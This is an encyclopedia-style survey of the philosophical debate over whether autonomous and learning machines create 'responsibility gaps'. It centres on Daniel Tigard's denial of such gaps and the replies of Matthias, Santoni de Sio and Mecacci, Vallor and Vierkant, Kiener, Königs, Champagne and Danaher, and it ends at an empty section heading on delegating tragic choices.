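# Replies to Daniel Tigard's claim that there is no techno-responsibility gap

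## Tigard's argument that no gap exists

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes an outcome and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. Philosophers have argued about such gaps since the early 2000s, when machines that learn from experience began to be used outside the laboratory. Most have accepted that the gap is real and asked how to close or prevent it. Daniel Tigard, a philosopher at the Technical University of Munich, denied that technology creates a gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard 2020), which appeared online in July 2020 and in print in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* the following year. "Techno-responsibility gap" is his term for a responsibility gap that technology, above all autonomous machines, supposedly creates.

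Suppose a driverless vehicle breaks a bystander's leg. The engineers who built it and the company that runs it all took due care, meaning they did as much to foresee and reduce risks as one can reasonably expect of people who build or use a machine. The bystander wants to know who is responsible.

### The worry about learning machines

The argument that nobody is responsible starts from conditions that most theories of responsibility share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), grouped these under control and asked who has control over a machine.

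Responsibility for ordinary machines is easy to assign. The manufacturer specifies what the device will do and, through the operating manual, passes control to the operator, who then knows what to expect. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down his own house with a candle that works normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users have not learned to expect that from candles.

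A learning machine does not fit this arrangement because its behaviour keeps changing after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a robot pet that adjusts its own gait and finds that galloping saves battery power. It gallops through the apartment, runs into a small child and injures him. The manufacturer did not program the gallop and could not have predicted it, and the parents only switched the robot on. Matthias thinks better engineering would not remove the problem. A system that learns by trial and error in its working environment has to make errors there, so its makers must permit mistakes they cannot foresee.

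Matthias therefore sees a dilemma. Society can give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic because of their usefulness in areas like medical diagnosis and traffic control, or it can keep them and accept harms for which nobody is responsible. Blaming the makers anyway would be unjust, since they lacked control.

Sparrow (2007) made a version of the argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. Sparrow argued that if a weapon that chooses its own targets commits what would normally be a war crime, it is unfair to blame the programmers or the commanding officer, who did not control the choice, and meaningless to blame the machine, which cannot suffer punishment. Since a just war requires that someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

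Matthias concedes that some harms have no culprit, which helps those who deny the gap. He describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it down a hole. He writes that "in fact, nobody" is responsible, and that society spreads the cost through means such as taxation and insurance. He did not consider such harms new or alarming in themselves, but he was alarmed that they were becoming more common in parts of life where people cannot do without the machines.

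### Three senses of responsibility

Tigard's reply depends on "responsible" having several meanings. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, a companion paper on whether machines can give answers, Tigard (2021) borrows a distinction from the philosopher David Shoemaker.

An act is attributable to an agent when it reflects the agent's character or values. When a neighbour returns a lost wallet with the cash still inside, for example, people attribute the act to her honesty.

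Answerability is the sense of responsibility in which someone owes others reasons for what she did. Shoemaker says more exactly that a person is answerable for an act if she could in principle cite her reasons for doing it instead of something else. Tigard's example is a friend who always chews with his mouth open. If we ask him why, "Sorry, I have a cold" is a perfectly good answer.

Accountability is the sense of responsibility in which others may fairly blame or praise someone. For Shoemaker, they are judging the quality of the person's regard for other people. If a friend promises to collect you from the hospital and forgets, for example, you resent it and she owes you an apology.

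People are often responsible in one of these senses but not in another. If a surgeon chooses the riskier of two operations for sound reasons and the patient dies, she still has to explain the choice to the family, though she may deserve no blame. Matthias's argument about control is most persuasive when responsibility means accountability. It is much less obvious that a lack of control rules out every other kind of responsibility.

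### Why Tigard denies the gap

In the abstract of *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard opposes two camps. Pessimists want to scale AI systems back drastically or stop them altogether. Papers by Noel Sharkey and Peter Asaro against autonomous weapons, both cited by Tigard, are examples of this view. Optimists think society can keep the machines and bridge the gap. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, for example, proposes that people who supervise and direct a machine can be responsible for what it does, much as they can for the conduct of people working under them (summarised in Danaher 2022, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*).

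The camps disagree about the remedy but agree that technology has opened a responsibility gap. Tigard denies that the gap exists, arguing in his abstract that moral responsibility is "a dynamic and flexible process" that can include new technological entities.

The companion papers show what he means by a process. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) describes the no-gap paper as a follow-up that explains how "pluralistic conceptions of responsibility" deal with the alleged gap. The companion paper relies on a tradition that goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment". Strawson drew attention to the reactive attitudes, responses such as resentment, indignation and gratitude through which people hold one another responsible.

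There are two ways to relate these attitudes to the facts. On one view, being responsible comes first, and whether resentment is correct depends on whether the agent had knowledge and control. On the other, holding responsible comes first. People resent, demand reasons, accept excuses and forgive, and to be responsible is just to be a suitable party to these exchanges. Tigard (2021) poses the same choice in *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, asking whether responsibility is a set of facts that can be discovered objectively or something more like a reaction or an interaction that varies with context. He leans toward interaction.

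In the answerability paper, Tigard follows the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh in arguing that finding out who knew what and who controlled what identifies the agent, but does not settle in what way that agent is responsible, or to whom. For example, when a child hurts someone knowingly and deliberately, adults still have to work out what response makes sense. Tigard then borrows a model from Michael McKenna, who compares responsibility to a conversation. Someone acts in a way that carries moral meaning, and the person affected responds, perhaps by demanding an explanation. The agent then gives an account, which may be a justification, an excuse or an admission of wrongdoing.

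If this is right, Matthias's argument is missing a step. He shows that nobody had the knowledge and control that blame ordinarily requires, but not that the whole conversation has broken down. People carry on such conversations all the time with limited knowledge and control.

Putting practice first creates a problem, though. A crowd that settles on a scapegoat is also engaged in a practice of blame, but that does not make the scapegoat responsible. *Find the Gap*, a 2024 paper on AI and responsible agency, credits Tigard with seeing that responsibility is "a flexible body of constructed social practices", but objects that he gives no clear account of what justifies them. His answerability paper contains the start of an answer. He writes there that people hold one another responsible partly to communicate their demands for moral regard and to improve future conduct, and that this makes sense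 only where the other party can understand the demand and respond to it. Scapegoating might not serve the first of these purposes. But a practice can be useful and still unfair to the person blamed, and Matthias feared that manufacturers would be treated unfairly in this way.

### What machines can and cannot be responsible for

The requirement that the other party can respond also limits what Tigard can say about machines. He finds it intuitively implausible that a machine's behaviour could express an underlying character, so he rules out attributability for machines. He also thinks they cannot be answerable in the full sense, because they do not have reasons as humans do.

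Tigard proposes a substitute he calls technological answerability, the capacity to recognise a human demand for an answer and respond to it. For example, an elderly woman asks her robotic assistant why the lights went down, and it replies that she sleeps better when night-time conditions begin at 19:00. A music app, asked why it played an unfamiliar band, replies that the record label paid for the placement. Tigard says he is not arguing that people should hold technology responsible in this way, only that such functions might solve some problems, and he concedes that they might also deceive users.

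In the bolder *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard sets out to show how people might hold artificially intelligent systems responsible, and his notes discuss sanctions. Courts fine corporations, after all, although a corporation is unlikely to respond to punishment as a person does. He allows that sanctions would probably work less well on a system more intelligent than humans, and that the responsibility he has in mind differs from the robust responsibility of natural moral agents. Such sanctions would not be punishment by Sparrow's standard, which requires real suffering. They look closer to training, or to a regulator's order to fix a fault, and one may doubt whether the word "responsible" adds much.

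Danaher, a legal philosopher, raised a similar doubt when he interviewed Tigard on his podcast, Philosophical Disquisitions. In the episode, *Is There A Techno-Responsibility Gap?*, they discussed whether applying responsibility concepts to machines is overly metaphorical.

### Danaher's two-part version

Danaher later gave a much simpler version of the no-gap argument while arguing that some gaps are welcome. In this version, if responsibility for what a machine does traces back to a human, people can hold that human responsible, and there is no gap. If it does not, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame or shame either, then the demand that somebody bear responsibility is, in Danaher's words, "illegitimate and ill-founded", so there is still no gap to fill.

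This argument depends on what counts as a gap. If a gap is a case in which nobody can fairly be held responsible, then a harm for which neither a human nor a machine can fairly be held responsible is a gap, and the argument describes the kind of case it is meant to rule out. To conclude that no gap exists, one needs two further premises. The first is that a gap also requires a legitimate demand for responsibility, and the second is that such a demand is legitimate only if somebody can fairly be held responsible. Together, these premises would make gaps impossible by definition, with or without machines, so how learning machines work would be irrelevant.

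Danaher's version of the argument matches Tigard's papers in some respects but fits them poorly in others. Tigard writes in the answerability paper that after technological harms "very often no one really deserves our accountability responses", which is close to what Danaher needs for the case without a fitting target. But the abstract of the no-gap paper bases the argument on the idea that responsibility is flexible and can take in new entities, whereas Danaher mentions the responsibility of machines as a further and more controversial suggestion. Tigard also thinks that demands for answers are, in most cases, "psychologically important and worth satisfying", even when people direct them at a device that cannot truly have reasons. That is hard to reconcile with dismissing the demand as unfounded.

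Tigard also allows that a person can take responsibility for a harm for which she would otherwise be blameless, a possibility that tracing leaves out. He holds that doctors should often do this after medical errors, and even after harms they could not have avoided. Such a doctor becomes responsible only by stepping forward.

Danaher's version of Tigard's argument covers what Tigard says about blame but leaves out much of what he says about answers and about taking responsibility. A critic who refutes this version has shown that a demand for blame can be legitimate even when there is nobody to meet it. Tigard could accept that and still maintain that the rest of the practice of responsibility continues.

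### The verdict on the driverless vehicle

The companion papers imply several separate judgments about responsibility for the bystander's injury. The engineers and the company took due care, so they don't deserve blame, and the vehicle is not the kind of thing that could. The accident doesn't reflect bad character in anyone. The bystander can still demand an explanation, which the company can give. Tigard would like the vehicle to be able to give one too, much as he imagines a self-driving car telling its user why the engine cuts out at red lights. Someone at the company who did nothing wrong could also take responsibility, apologise and see that the vehicle behaves differently in future.

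Tigard thinks that is enough for the practices of responsibility to apply to the case, and that technology has therefore opened no gap. He offers nothing more to a bystander who has had the explanation and the apology but still wants somebody to blame.

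## Conceptual arguments over whether responsibility can be missing

Tigard denied the gap by separating several senses of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) made a similar separation in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, but concluded that there are more gaps than Matthias had thought. They describe four, each in a different form of responsibility.

Their paper is not a reply to Tigard. *Philosophy & Technology* received it on 26 May 2020, about six weeks before *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* came out online on 9 July. The journal accepted the final version in March 2021, which left time to add a response, but Tigard does not appear in the reference list, so readers have to work out how the paper's arguments bear on his.

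### Four gaps instead of one

The culpability gap is the one Matthias described. Culpability is blameworthiness for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control, and AI gives people new and legitimate excuses by making outcomes harder to predict and prevent. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a crash involving a driver whose car has an automated driving system from one company, software from a second and machine learning from a third, and uses data from many other drivers. The crash is avoidable, but no individual could have foreseen or prevented it. They think this problem is older than learning machines, because bureaucracies and companies already spread decisions so widely that no single person is to blame for the result, which is known as the problem of many hands.

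Their notion of moral accountability is close to what Tigard calls answerability. It is the duty, in at least some circumstances, to explain one's reasons and actions to others. AI makes such explanations harder to give because the software is opaque and many people are involved in a decision. In their example, a doctor who relies on a deep-learning system for a diagnosis cannot explain the diagnosis to her patient, because she cannot see how the system tells a positive case from a negative one, and to a large extent neither can its designers.

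Public accountability is the duty of public agents to explain their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them. When a government agency automates its decisions, discretion passes from officials who used to meet citizens to programmers and data analysts. The public rarely sees these people, who often work for private contractors. Some American states used contractors' systems to allocate welfare benefits, and when the systems made mistakes, the contractors could not or would not explain them.

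Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to promote goals that society shares and to prevent harm. People who design or use AI may not know they have this duty, or may lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. For example, a manager at an IT company may sincerely believe that her products benefit the public by making life more comfortable, and that it is not her job to limit their effects on people's privacy or well-being.

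Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "gap" for any case in which people exercise less responsibility than they ought to. Matthias and Tigard argued about a narrower kind of gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Not all of Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's gaps are of that kind. It may be fair to blame the manager, since she ought to know better, and a contractor who could explain a mistake but refuses is open to blame too. The broader definition makes it easier to show that gaps exist, but fewer of those gaps count against Tigard.

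### Bridges that collapse with nobody at fault

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "deflationism" for the view that the responsibility gap is neither new nor a problem. They single out Simpson and Müller (2015) as deflationists for *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, which defends autonomous weapons against Sparrow.

Simpson and Müller deny that a weapon's partial autonomy excuses the people who deploy it. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, is responsible for killings by the children he abducted and armed, even though those children could make some choices of their own. But Simpson and Müller accept that machines can create a gap in blame, and they use a bridge as an example. Its builders have to meet a "tolerance level", a required degree of reliability that takes into account what the bridge costs, what it is worth and who bears the risk. If the bridge is marked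 for five tons and collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is responsible, whereas the engineer is responsible if it collapses because he put too much sand in the concrete. But if it falls after rain of a kind expected once in 300 years, nobody is at fault, because making it strong enough to survive would have wasted resources. They think autonomous weapons can also fail without anyone being to blame, and that this is acceptable if the risks are low enough and fairly distributed.

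Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and acceptable, but they object that the comparison assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Engineers and courts have a fair idea of what due care means for a bridge, but lawyers are now arguing about what it means for AI. The usual legal assumptions about foresight and control may not apply when a system behaves unpredictably and several companies have shaped it. Its designers may not even be able to know that it discriminates against some group.

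They also worry about who will set the standard. If the tolerance level is the best that technology allows, engineers will seem the right people to decide it, but they may honestly believe they did everything one could expect when a well-informed outsider would disagree. Courts faced a similar problem with medical negligence and moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of good practice.

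The worry about experts is a little unfair to Simpson and Müller, who say that moral considerations help set the tolerance level and that public authorities have a duty to regulate. The point about due care is harder to answer because engineers can estimate how often a 300-year flood comes, but a new learning system has no comparable record.

### What this means for Tigard

Simpson and Müller admit a gap in blame and say society can live with it, whereas Tigard says there is no gap. But his approach excuses the makers of the driverless vehicle only because they took due care. If nobody can yet say what due care requires of them, it is too early to excuse them. Tigard could reply that people have always worked out such standards by demanding answers and arguing over them. A standard may emerge that way, but this doesn't settle whether the makers met it.

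The objection about experts mostly misses him. In the conversation he describes, the injured bystander takes part and can reject the company's account.

Of the four gaps, Tigard largely concedes the culpability gap, since he thinks that very often nobody deserves blame after a technological harm. He can deny that this is a responsibility gap only by insisting that other senses of responsibility still apply.

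His strongest case is the gap in moral accountability. The doctor can explain why she trusted the system, and a better system might also provide some explanation. But the patient asked for the reasons for her diagnosis. If she can't get them from either the doctor or the software, a more flexible idea of responsibility won't provide them.

Tigard's argument can do little about the other two gaps. The worry about public accountability is that governments are letting it lapse, not that it has become conceptually impossible, and the remedy for a contractor that withholds information is a rule requiring disclosure. Tigard's practices might help with active responsibility. He writes, in a passage that *Find the Gap* quotes, that in holding others to account "we want to see that the future is better than the past". Having to answer for a harm might teach the IT manager that she had a duty, but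 only after someone has suffered the harm.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would address all four gaps through "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons. It sets two conditions for the whole system, which includes the machine and the people and organisations around it. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Tracing requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person involved in design, development or use understands what the system can and cannot do, and knows and can fulfil her role as someone others may legitimately hold responsible. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the legal process concentrated on the operator on board. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would also assign some culpability to Uber, for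 testing unsafe features on public roads, and to the state authorities, for allowing the tests in order to attract technology companies.

### A patient with nobody to face

In *Find the Gap*, Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant reply directly to Tigard and agree with much of what he says. Like him, they think Matthias put too much weight on knowledge and control. Psychological research suggests that people often don't know why they acted and make up reasons when asked, yet they still hold one another responsible.

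Vallor and Vierkant also offer the justification for practices of responsibility they find missing in Tigard. They argue that these practices are justified when they make people more responsible over time. On their view, being responsible is a skill that needs upkeep, more like mountain biking than lactose intolerance, and other people's reactions help to maintain it.

These reactions only work on someone who can feel them. A person who has hurt you can feel shame at your anger and can lose your trust. Vallor and Vierkant call this openness vulnerability. Their main example compares two wrong diagnoses that each leave a patient permanently disabled. In the first, a clinician makes the mistake and cannot say, even in hindsight, why she missed the right answer. She and the patient both know that she must answer for it, and the patient's sense of betrayal may make her more careful in future.

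In the second case, the patient uploads test results and an autonomous system returns the diagnosis. A medical professional, working in a team with software engineers and data scientists, occasionally checks samples of the system's output. None of them has met the patient, and it is unclear which of them, if any, owes her an answer. Vallor and Vierkant say that if nobody does, there is no exchange of responsibility.

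They then change the second case so that one medic alone invents, builds and deploys the system. The software is just as opaque, but now it is obvious who must answer. They conclude that the gap comes mainly from dividing the work among many people rather than from opacity.

A hospital could appoint somebody to answer to patients, but Vallor and Vierkant doubt this would be enough. They describe an airline desk agent facing a stranded passenger. Automated systems made the decisions, and the agent can do little except point to an app. The passenger and the agent both know it would be unfair to direct the passenger's anger at the agent, and nobody becomes more responsible as a result.

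This is a serious objection to Tigard's idea that machines might answer for themselves. The robotic assistant that explains why it dimmed the lights gives its owner information, but it has nothing to lose if she is angry. Vallor and Vierkant think Tigard may be "overly sanguine" about working through such gaps, but they concede that the gap they describe is "hardly unique" to autonomous systems, since corporations and bureaucracies produce it too. Tigard could therefore still claim, strictly speaking, that technology creates no gap, while admitting that it widens one that organisations had already opened. He would find it harder to maintain that the ordinary practice of responsibility carries on if the second diagnosis is right.

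### Too much responsibility

Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that nearly everyone in the same large group of contributors is responsible. The argument starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over and kills a child. It would be appalling if the driver shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the driver owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have prevented the death.

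Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm, whether or not she did anything wrong. Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason we fail to satisfy still gives us reason to do the next best thing. A parent who misses a promised trip to the beach should go the next day, or at least apologise. Kiener argues that, for the lorry driver, a core part of the next best thing is to answer to the family. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases and does not claim to have proved it.

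Suppose Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a safe clearing. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the two factors combine and the car crashes. Neither would have caused the crash alone, but Carol and Dan both contributed and both had a duty to guard against accidents, so both are answerable. The same reasoning applies to testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants. A small contribution may weaken the obligation to answer but does not remove it.

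Kiener calls the result responsibility abundance. It creates a dilemma, because making everybody answer is impractical and picking out a few is arbitrary and unjust. Kiener thinks someone who volunteers to take responsibility can ease the problem, because others may then hold her answerable without singling her out unfairly.

Tigard may need this argument more than he realises. He takes his account of answerability from Shoemaker, who holds that people are answerable for what reflects their judgment and explicitly says that the lorry driver is not answerable for the death. By that standard, engineers who took due care are not answerable for the bystander's injury either, so they do not owe an explanation for it unless Kiener's condition is added.

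Vallor and Vierkant would probably not accept that Kiener's two requirements, a causal contribution and a general duty, are enough. The data scientist in the second diagnosis meets both, but the patient never trusted her and does not know she exists. Kiener can say that the patient has many people to ask, but the patient may still not find anyone who considers the question theirs to answer.

Kiener also answers the possible objection that blame is still missing, arguing that a responsibility gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but nobody considers that a gap. Once people have a fair system for demanding answers, those who believe in gaps have to show why anyone needs blame as well. This reply states Tigard's position more clearly than Tigard does, but it rests on a moral claim about what victims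 need, which conceptual analysis cannot establish.

### Replacing the concept

By this point the participants mean different things by "gap". Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines it as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that can be assigned under leading theories and the amount that robust intuitions require. On that definition, there can be a gap even when somebody is partly responsible. A strong enough intuition that somebody deserves blame would also count against Tigard, however many explanations the company involved gave.

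Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, define a gap more narrowly, as a case where blame is appropriate but impossible to assign. They argue that this never happens, because either the harm is blameless or the blame belongs indirectly to people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. Their argument resembles Danaher's two-part version of Tigard's argument and depends just as heavily on how one defines a gap.

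In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) goes further and argues that the concept itself is defective. After comparing the definitions in use, Veluwenkamp proposes replacing the concept with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A control misalignment occurs when control is not distributed as it should be. If investigators cannot tell which of three suppliers was careless, they face an epistemic gap and need better records. If a safety driver is supposed to stop a car but has no time to react, control is misaligned, which is a problem even before anyone gets hurt.

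This is useful in practice because both problems suggest something to fix. But it leaves out the case that divides Tigard from Matthias, in which investigators know everything, the right people had control, and there is still nobody to blame. Veluwenkamp can call that case an accident, though Matthias would say that such accidents are about to become much more common.

### Which comes first, being responsible or holding responsible

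Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think the debate has stalled because its participants disagree about whether being responsible comes before holding someone responsible or, as Strawson's followers think, the other way round. This disagreement is older than AI.

Oimann and Tollon use writers' language to sort them by whether they put being responsible or holding responsible first, and by whether they find a gap. Sparrow and Johannes Himmelreich both put being responsible first. Sparrow finds a gap, but Himmelreich finds none, because a commander who cannot control a particular killing by an autonomous weapon still controls the risk of it. Oimann and Tollon place Tigard with Coeckelbergh among those who put holding responsible first and deny the gap, because he draws on Strawson and calls responsibility "a dynamic enterprise". This is a reasonable reading of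 Tigard's no-gap paper, but his companion paper on answerability relies on McKenna, who denies that either comes first. Oimann and Tollon recommend McKenna's view as a possible way to reconcile the two camps.

If they have placed Tigard correctly, he faces a problem. Experiments suggest that people are willing to blame robots, and if holding responsible is prior to being responsible, that seems to be a reason to think robots are responsible. Few philosophers want to say so, although Oimann and Tollon list Tigard's *Artificial Moral Responsibility* among the exceptions. The usual solution is to require that the reaction be fitting. If someone mistakes a floating stick for a snake, their fear is understandable but doesn't fit the stick. Anger at a robot might be unfitting in the same way.

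But if reactions have to be fitting, a gap becomes possible again, because people may be angry about a real injury when nobody is a fitting target for their anger. This is close to what worried Matthias. Oimann and Tollon found no author who puts holding responsible first and still believes in a gap, and they call the combination highly improbable. Vallor and Vierkant seem to hold both views. Like Tigard, they treat reactions such as resentment as part of what responsibility is, and they think people can be left with nobody to direct those reactions at.

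## Moral arguments over whether a gap would be bad

Most people who argue over definitions assume that a responsibility gap would be bad. Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts this. He accepts that gaps may exist but thinks nobody has clearly explained when they occur or why anyone should worry about them.

### When a gap could occur

Königs is interested in accountability, so he asks whether anyone may fairly be blamed. He defines a gap as a case where it is unfair to blame anybody for what a machine did, and where the reason is the machine's autonomy, not something unrelated such as a general lack of free will. Some writers add the condition that people want to hold somebody to account. Königs treats this as optional, because it makes sense to ask whether a gap matters even when nobody is angry.

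Königs then imagines an engineer who designs, builds, programs and operates an autonomous vehicle alone, so that the problem of many hands doesn't arise. Once the vehicle sets off, she can't control it or predict precisely what it will do. She makes no effort beforehand to work out what might go wrong, and the vehicle injures some bystanders. Königs thinks she is plainly to blame because she was careless, and that she would be even more to blame if she had known the risk was high or had wanted to hurt people. He concludes that a gap can plausibly occur only when the harm does not result from carelessness or malice.

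This creates a dilemma for those who believe in gaps. They can reject the constraint and say that a machine's autonomy excuses even careless and malicious people, which is hard to believe. Or they can accept it, but then they must say what autonomy does excuse. Someone who takes due care with an ordinary machine is not to blame for an accident either, so Königs asks for an example of conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one.

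Matthias could answer by comparing harms instead of conduct. A manufacturer that had programmed the robot pet to gallop would be to blame for the child's injury, whereas a careful one whose pet learned to gallop by itself has an excuse. Himmelreich uses a similar comparison in his definition of a gap, which requires that a human who had done what the machine did would have been responsible. Königs objects that this depends on which human one imagines, since some would have had an excuse. That is a fair objection to a general definition, but the comparison in Matthias's example is specific. So there probably are cases of the kind Königs asks for, though all of them involve people who took due care.

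### Incentives and just war

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that designers and operators will have less reason to prevent harm the more easily they can escape blame. Königs distinguishes three pressures that a gap might remove: blame, a moral duty to compensate victims, and punishment. The worry is that if nobody is responsible, it would be unjust to impose any of them, and people could be as careless as they liked.

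His constraint addresses this because careless and malicious people do not fall into a gap, so others may still blame them, make them pay and punish them. A gap excuses only people who took due care. Königs adds that the worry is weaker for compensation and punishment than for blame, because it may sometimes be fair to make a blameless person pay for damage she caused, and punishing even blameless carelessness might be justifiable as a deterrent.

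Like Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, however, Königs admits that due care is hard to define for a new technology, so people will sometimes get more or less blame than they deserve. He calls this a difficulty in knowing who is responsible, not an absence of responsibility. The distinction is sound, but it does little to preserve incentives, which depend on what people expect to happen to them. If a developer knows that no court can tell whether its testing was adequate, it has less reason to test, even if it would deserve blame for testing too little. Königs says he is discussing the pressures people could justly face, not those they actually face, so his argument doesn't resolve this practical worry.

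*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, also defends the view that a gap need not be a problem. It points out that preventing harm doesn't always require punishment. If hiring software ignores every cover letter from a woman, a programmer may be able to repair it and so protect later applicants, though somebody still needs a reason to look for the fault.

Königs also answers Sparrow's claim that a just war requires someone who can bear responsibility for the deaths in it. The usual rules require armies to attack only military targets, to keep unintended harm in proportion to the military gain, and to use the least harmful means available. An army can obey or break these rules whether or not anyone is responsible for a particular death. Sparrow also thinks that killing people when nobody can answer for it treats them like vermin. Königs replies that an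 army can show respect in other ways, such as monuments or a minute's silence, and above all by sparing civilians, which autonomous weapons might help it do.

### How close Königs comes to Tigard

In a footnote, Königs lists Tigard among those who deny that gaps occur. He also thanks Tigard for feedback but does not discuss his argument. Their positions differ little. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer defined a gap as a case in which nobody is responsible although it would be appropriate to hold somebody responsible. In another footnote, Königs accepts this definition as legitimate and says that, if he used it, his claim would simply be that gaps "do not exist at all".

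The two definitions give different answers in the case of the driverless vehicle. If its careful makers are blameless because the vehicle taught itself a manoeuvre they could not have foreseen, both of Königs's conditions are satisfied and there is a gap, though he sees no reason to be troubled by it. On the other definition, a gap also requires that it be appropriate to hold somebody responsible. The bystander may badly want someone to blame, but that wish does not make blame appropriate if nobody did anything wrong, so there is no gap.

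The bystander is in the same position either way. Königs considers whether gaps could be bad simply because they frustrate people's wish to blame somebody, and finds it odd to want more wrongdoing just so that people have someone to blame. Tigard would offer the bystander an explanation and perhaps an apology, neither of which Königs discusses. But they differ about blame mainly in how they use a word.

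Later writers have therefore classified Königs differently. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, list him with Tigard among those who question whether gaps are possible. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, lists him among those who accept gaps but consider them harmless.

### Whether a harmless gap makes sense

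Marc Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, thinks Königs's position is incoherent. He compares "responsibility gap" to "calamity", a word whose meaning includes being bad. A hurricane far out at sea may trouble nobody, but then it is not a calamity. Similarly, he argues, responsibility is a good thing and a gap is a lack of it, so anyone who admits there is a gap also admits there is a problem. On his view, Tigard's outright denial of the gap at least avoids this inconsistency.

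Königs anticipates this in a footnote, where he says that if badness is part of the definition, he will deny that there are gaps. Champagne quotes the footnote at the end of his paper and says he would count a switch to denying gaps outright as progress. But Königs could make that switch without changing his mind about any accident. He would still say that nobody is to blame for the broken leg and that this is no cause for alarm.

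Champagne also argues, without relying on the word, that if it is good to be able to assign responsibility, it must be bad to be unable to. This is true when someone deserves blame but others cannot find or reach her. When nobody deserves blame, being unable to assign it just reflects the facts. For example, a court that cannot convict anyone over a death has failed if the victim was murdered, but not if he died of a heart attack.

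Champagne also objects that Königs underestimates autonomy. He argues that nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine will do, so it makes no sense to ask the engineer to try. He compares such a machine to a revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are cartoon cowboys that choose their own direction, and asks whether it would be fair to hold a police officer responsible for where they went. The example supports Königs more than Champagne, because an officer who knows that the bullets may go anywhere and fires them in a crowded street is reckless, and so is whoever issued the gun. Champagne himself recommends that people refrain from releasing such machines, or answer for them if they do.

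### Why Danaher welcomes some gaps

Danaher goes further than Königs and argues that some gaps are good. His argument starts from tragic choices, which are conflicts between obligations or values that no decision can resolve without leaving a moral remainder. Suppose a doctor has two dying patients, aged 80 and 50, and can save only one. Danaher thinks the sense that she has failed the other patient remains even if we say that she cannot have a duty to do the impossible, or that she should save whoever will gain more years of healthy life.

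Danaher draws on Bernard Williams, who compared conflicts of belief with conflicts of desire. If you believe you married on a Friday and then discover it was a Saturday, the old belief disappears. But if you want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and choose Aruba, you may still regret missing New York. Williams thought moral conflicts are like conflicts of desire. Danaher adds that values such as freedom and security have no common scale, and that one person's life cannot simply make up for another's.

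Anyone who thinks that moral conflicts always have a right answer will reject Danaher's argument. He replies that it may require only that choices seem tragic to people, or that people are unsure. That version is easier to accept but less ambitious. If what remains after a tragic choice is only a feeling, the case for leaving gaps open is that it spares people distress, and one has to weigh that against whatever others lose.

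Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices, all of which have costs:

- Illusionism means persuading oneself that there is no conflict, as people do when they say they care about the climate and keep taking international flights. It protects them from guilt and indecision, but it rewards ignorance and can collapse when the facts become hard to avoid.
- Delegation means letting someone else decide. Two farmers who cannot agree on a fair division of a field can ask an arbitrator. The burden then falls on the person who decides, and people who always delegate may lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves.
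- Responsibilisation means making the choice and accepting responsibility for it. This develops moral character, but it can cause severe distress, and others may punish the person who chose merely because they would have chosen differently.

Danaher says that a machine can take over a decision without suffering from it. But delegation spares the machine's user guilt and blame only if people do not then trace responsibility for the result back to the user. Danaher therefore thinks that people sometimes have to accept that nobody has a duty to take responsibility for the choice, and that nobody should bear the blame for it afterwards.

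He illustrates the harm that delegation does to people with the workers who review disturbing posts for Facebook. Rebecca Crootof, reviewing the paper for the online journal Jotwell (2022), extends the point to drone operators and to people who watch footage from police cameras. But much of the harm in these jobs comes from looking at the material. Software could spare the reviewers that harm even if Facebook remained fully responsible for every post it removed, so the example supports automation more than it supports responsibility gaps.

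A better example is a hospital management team dividing its funds among treatments for different illnesses. Whatever the managers decide, some patients will lose out, and there may be too many considerations for them to weigh. Danaher thinks a machine could make the allocation if people have good reason to trust it and it takes the competing values into account.

### Objections to delegating the choice

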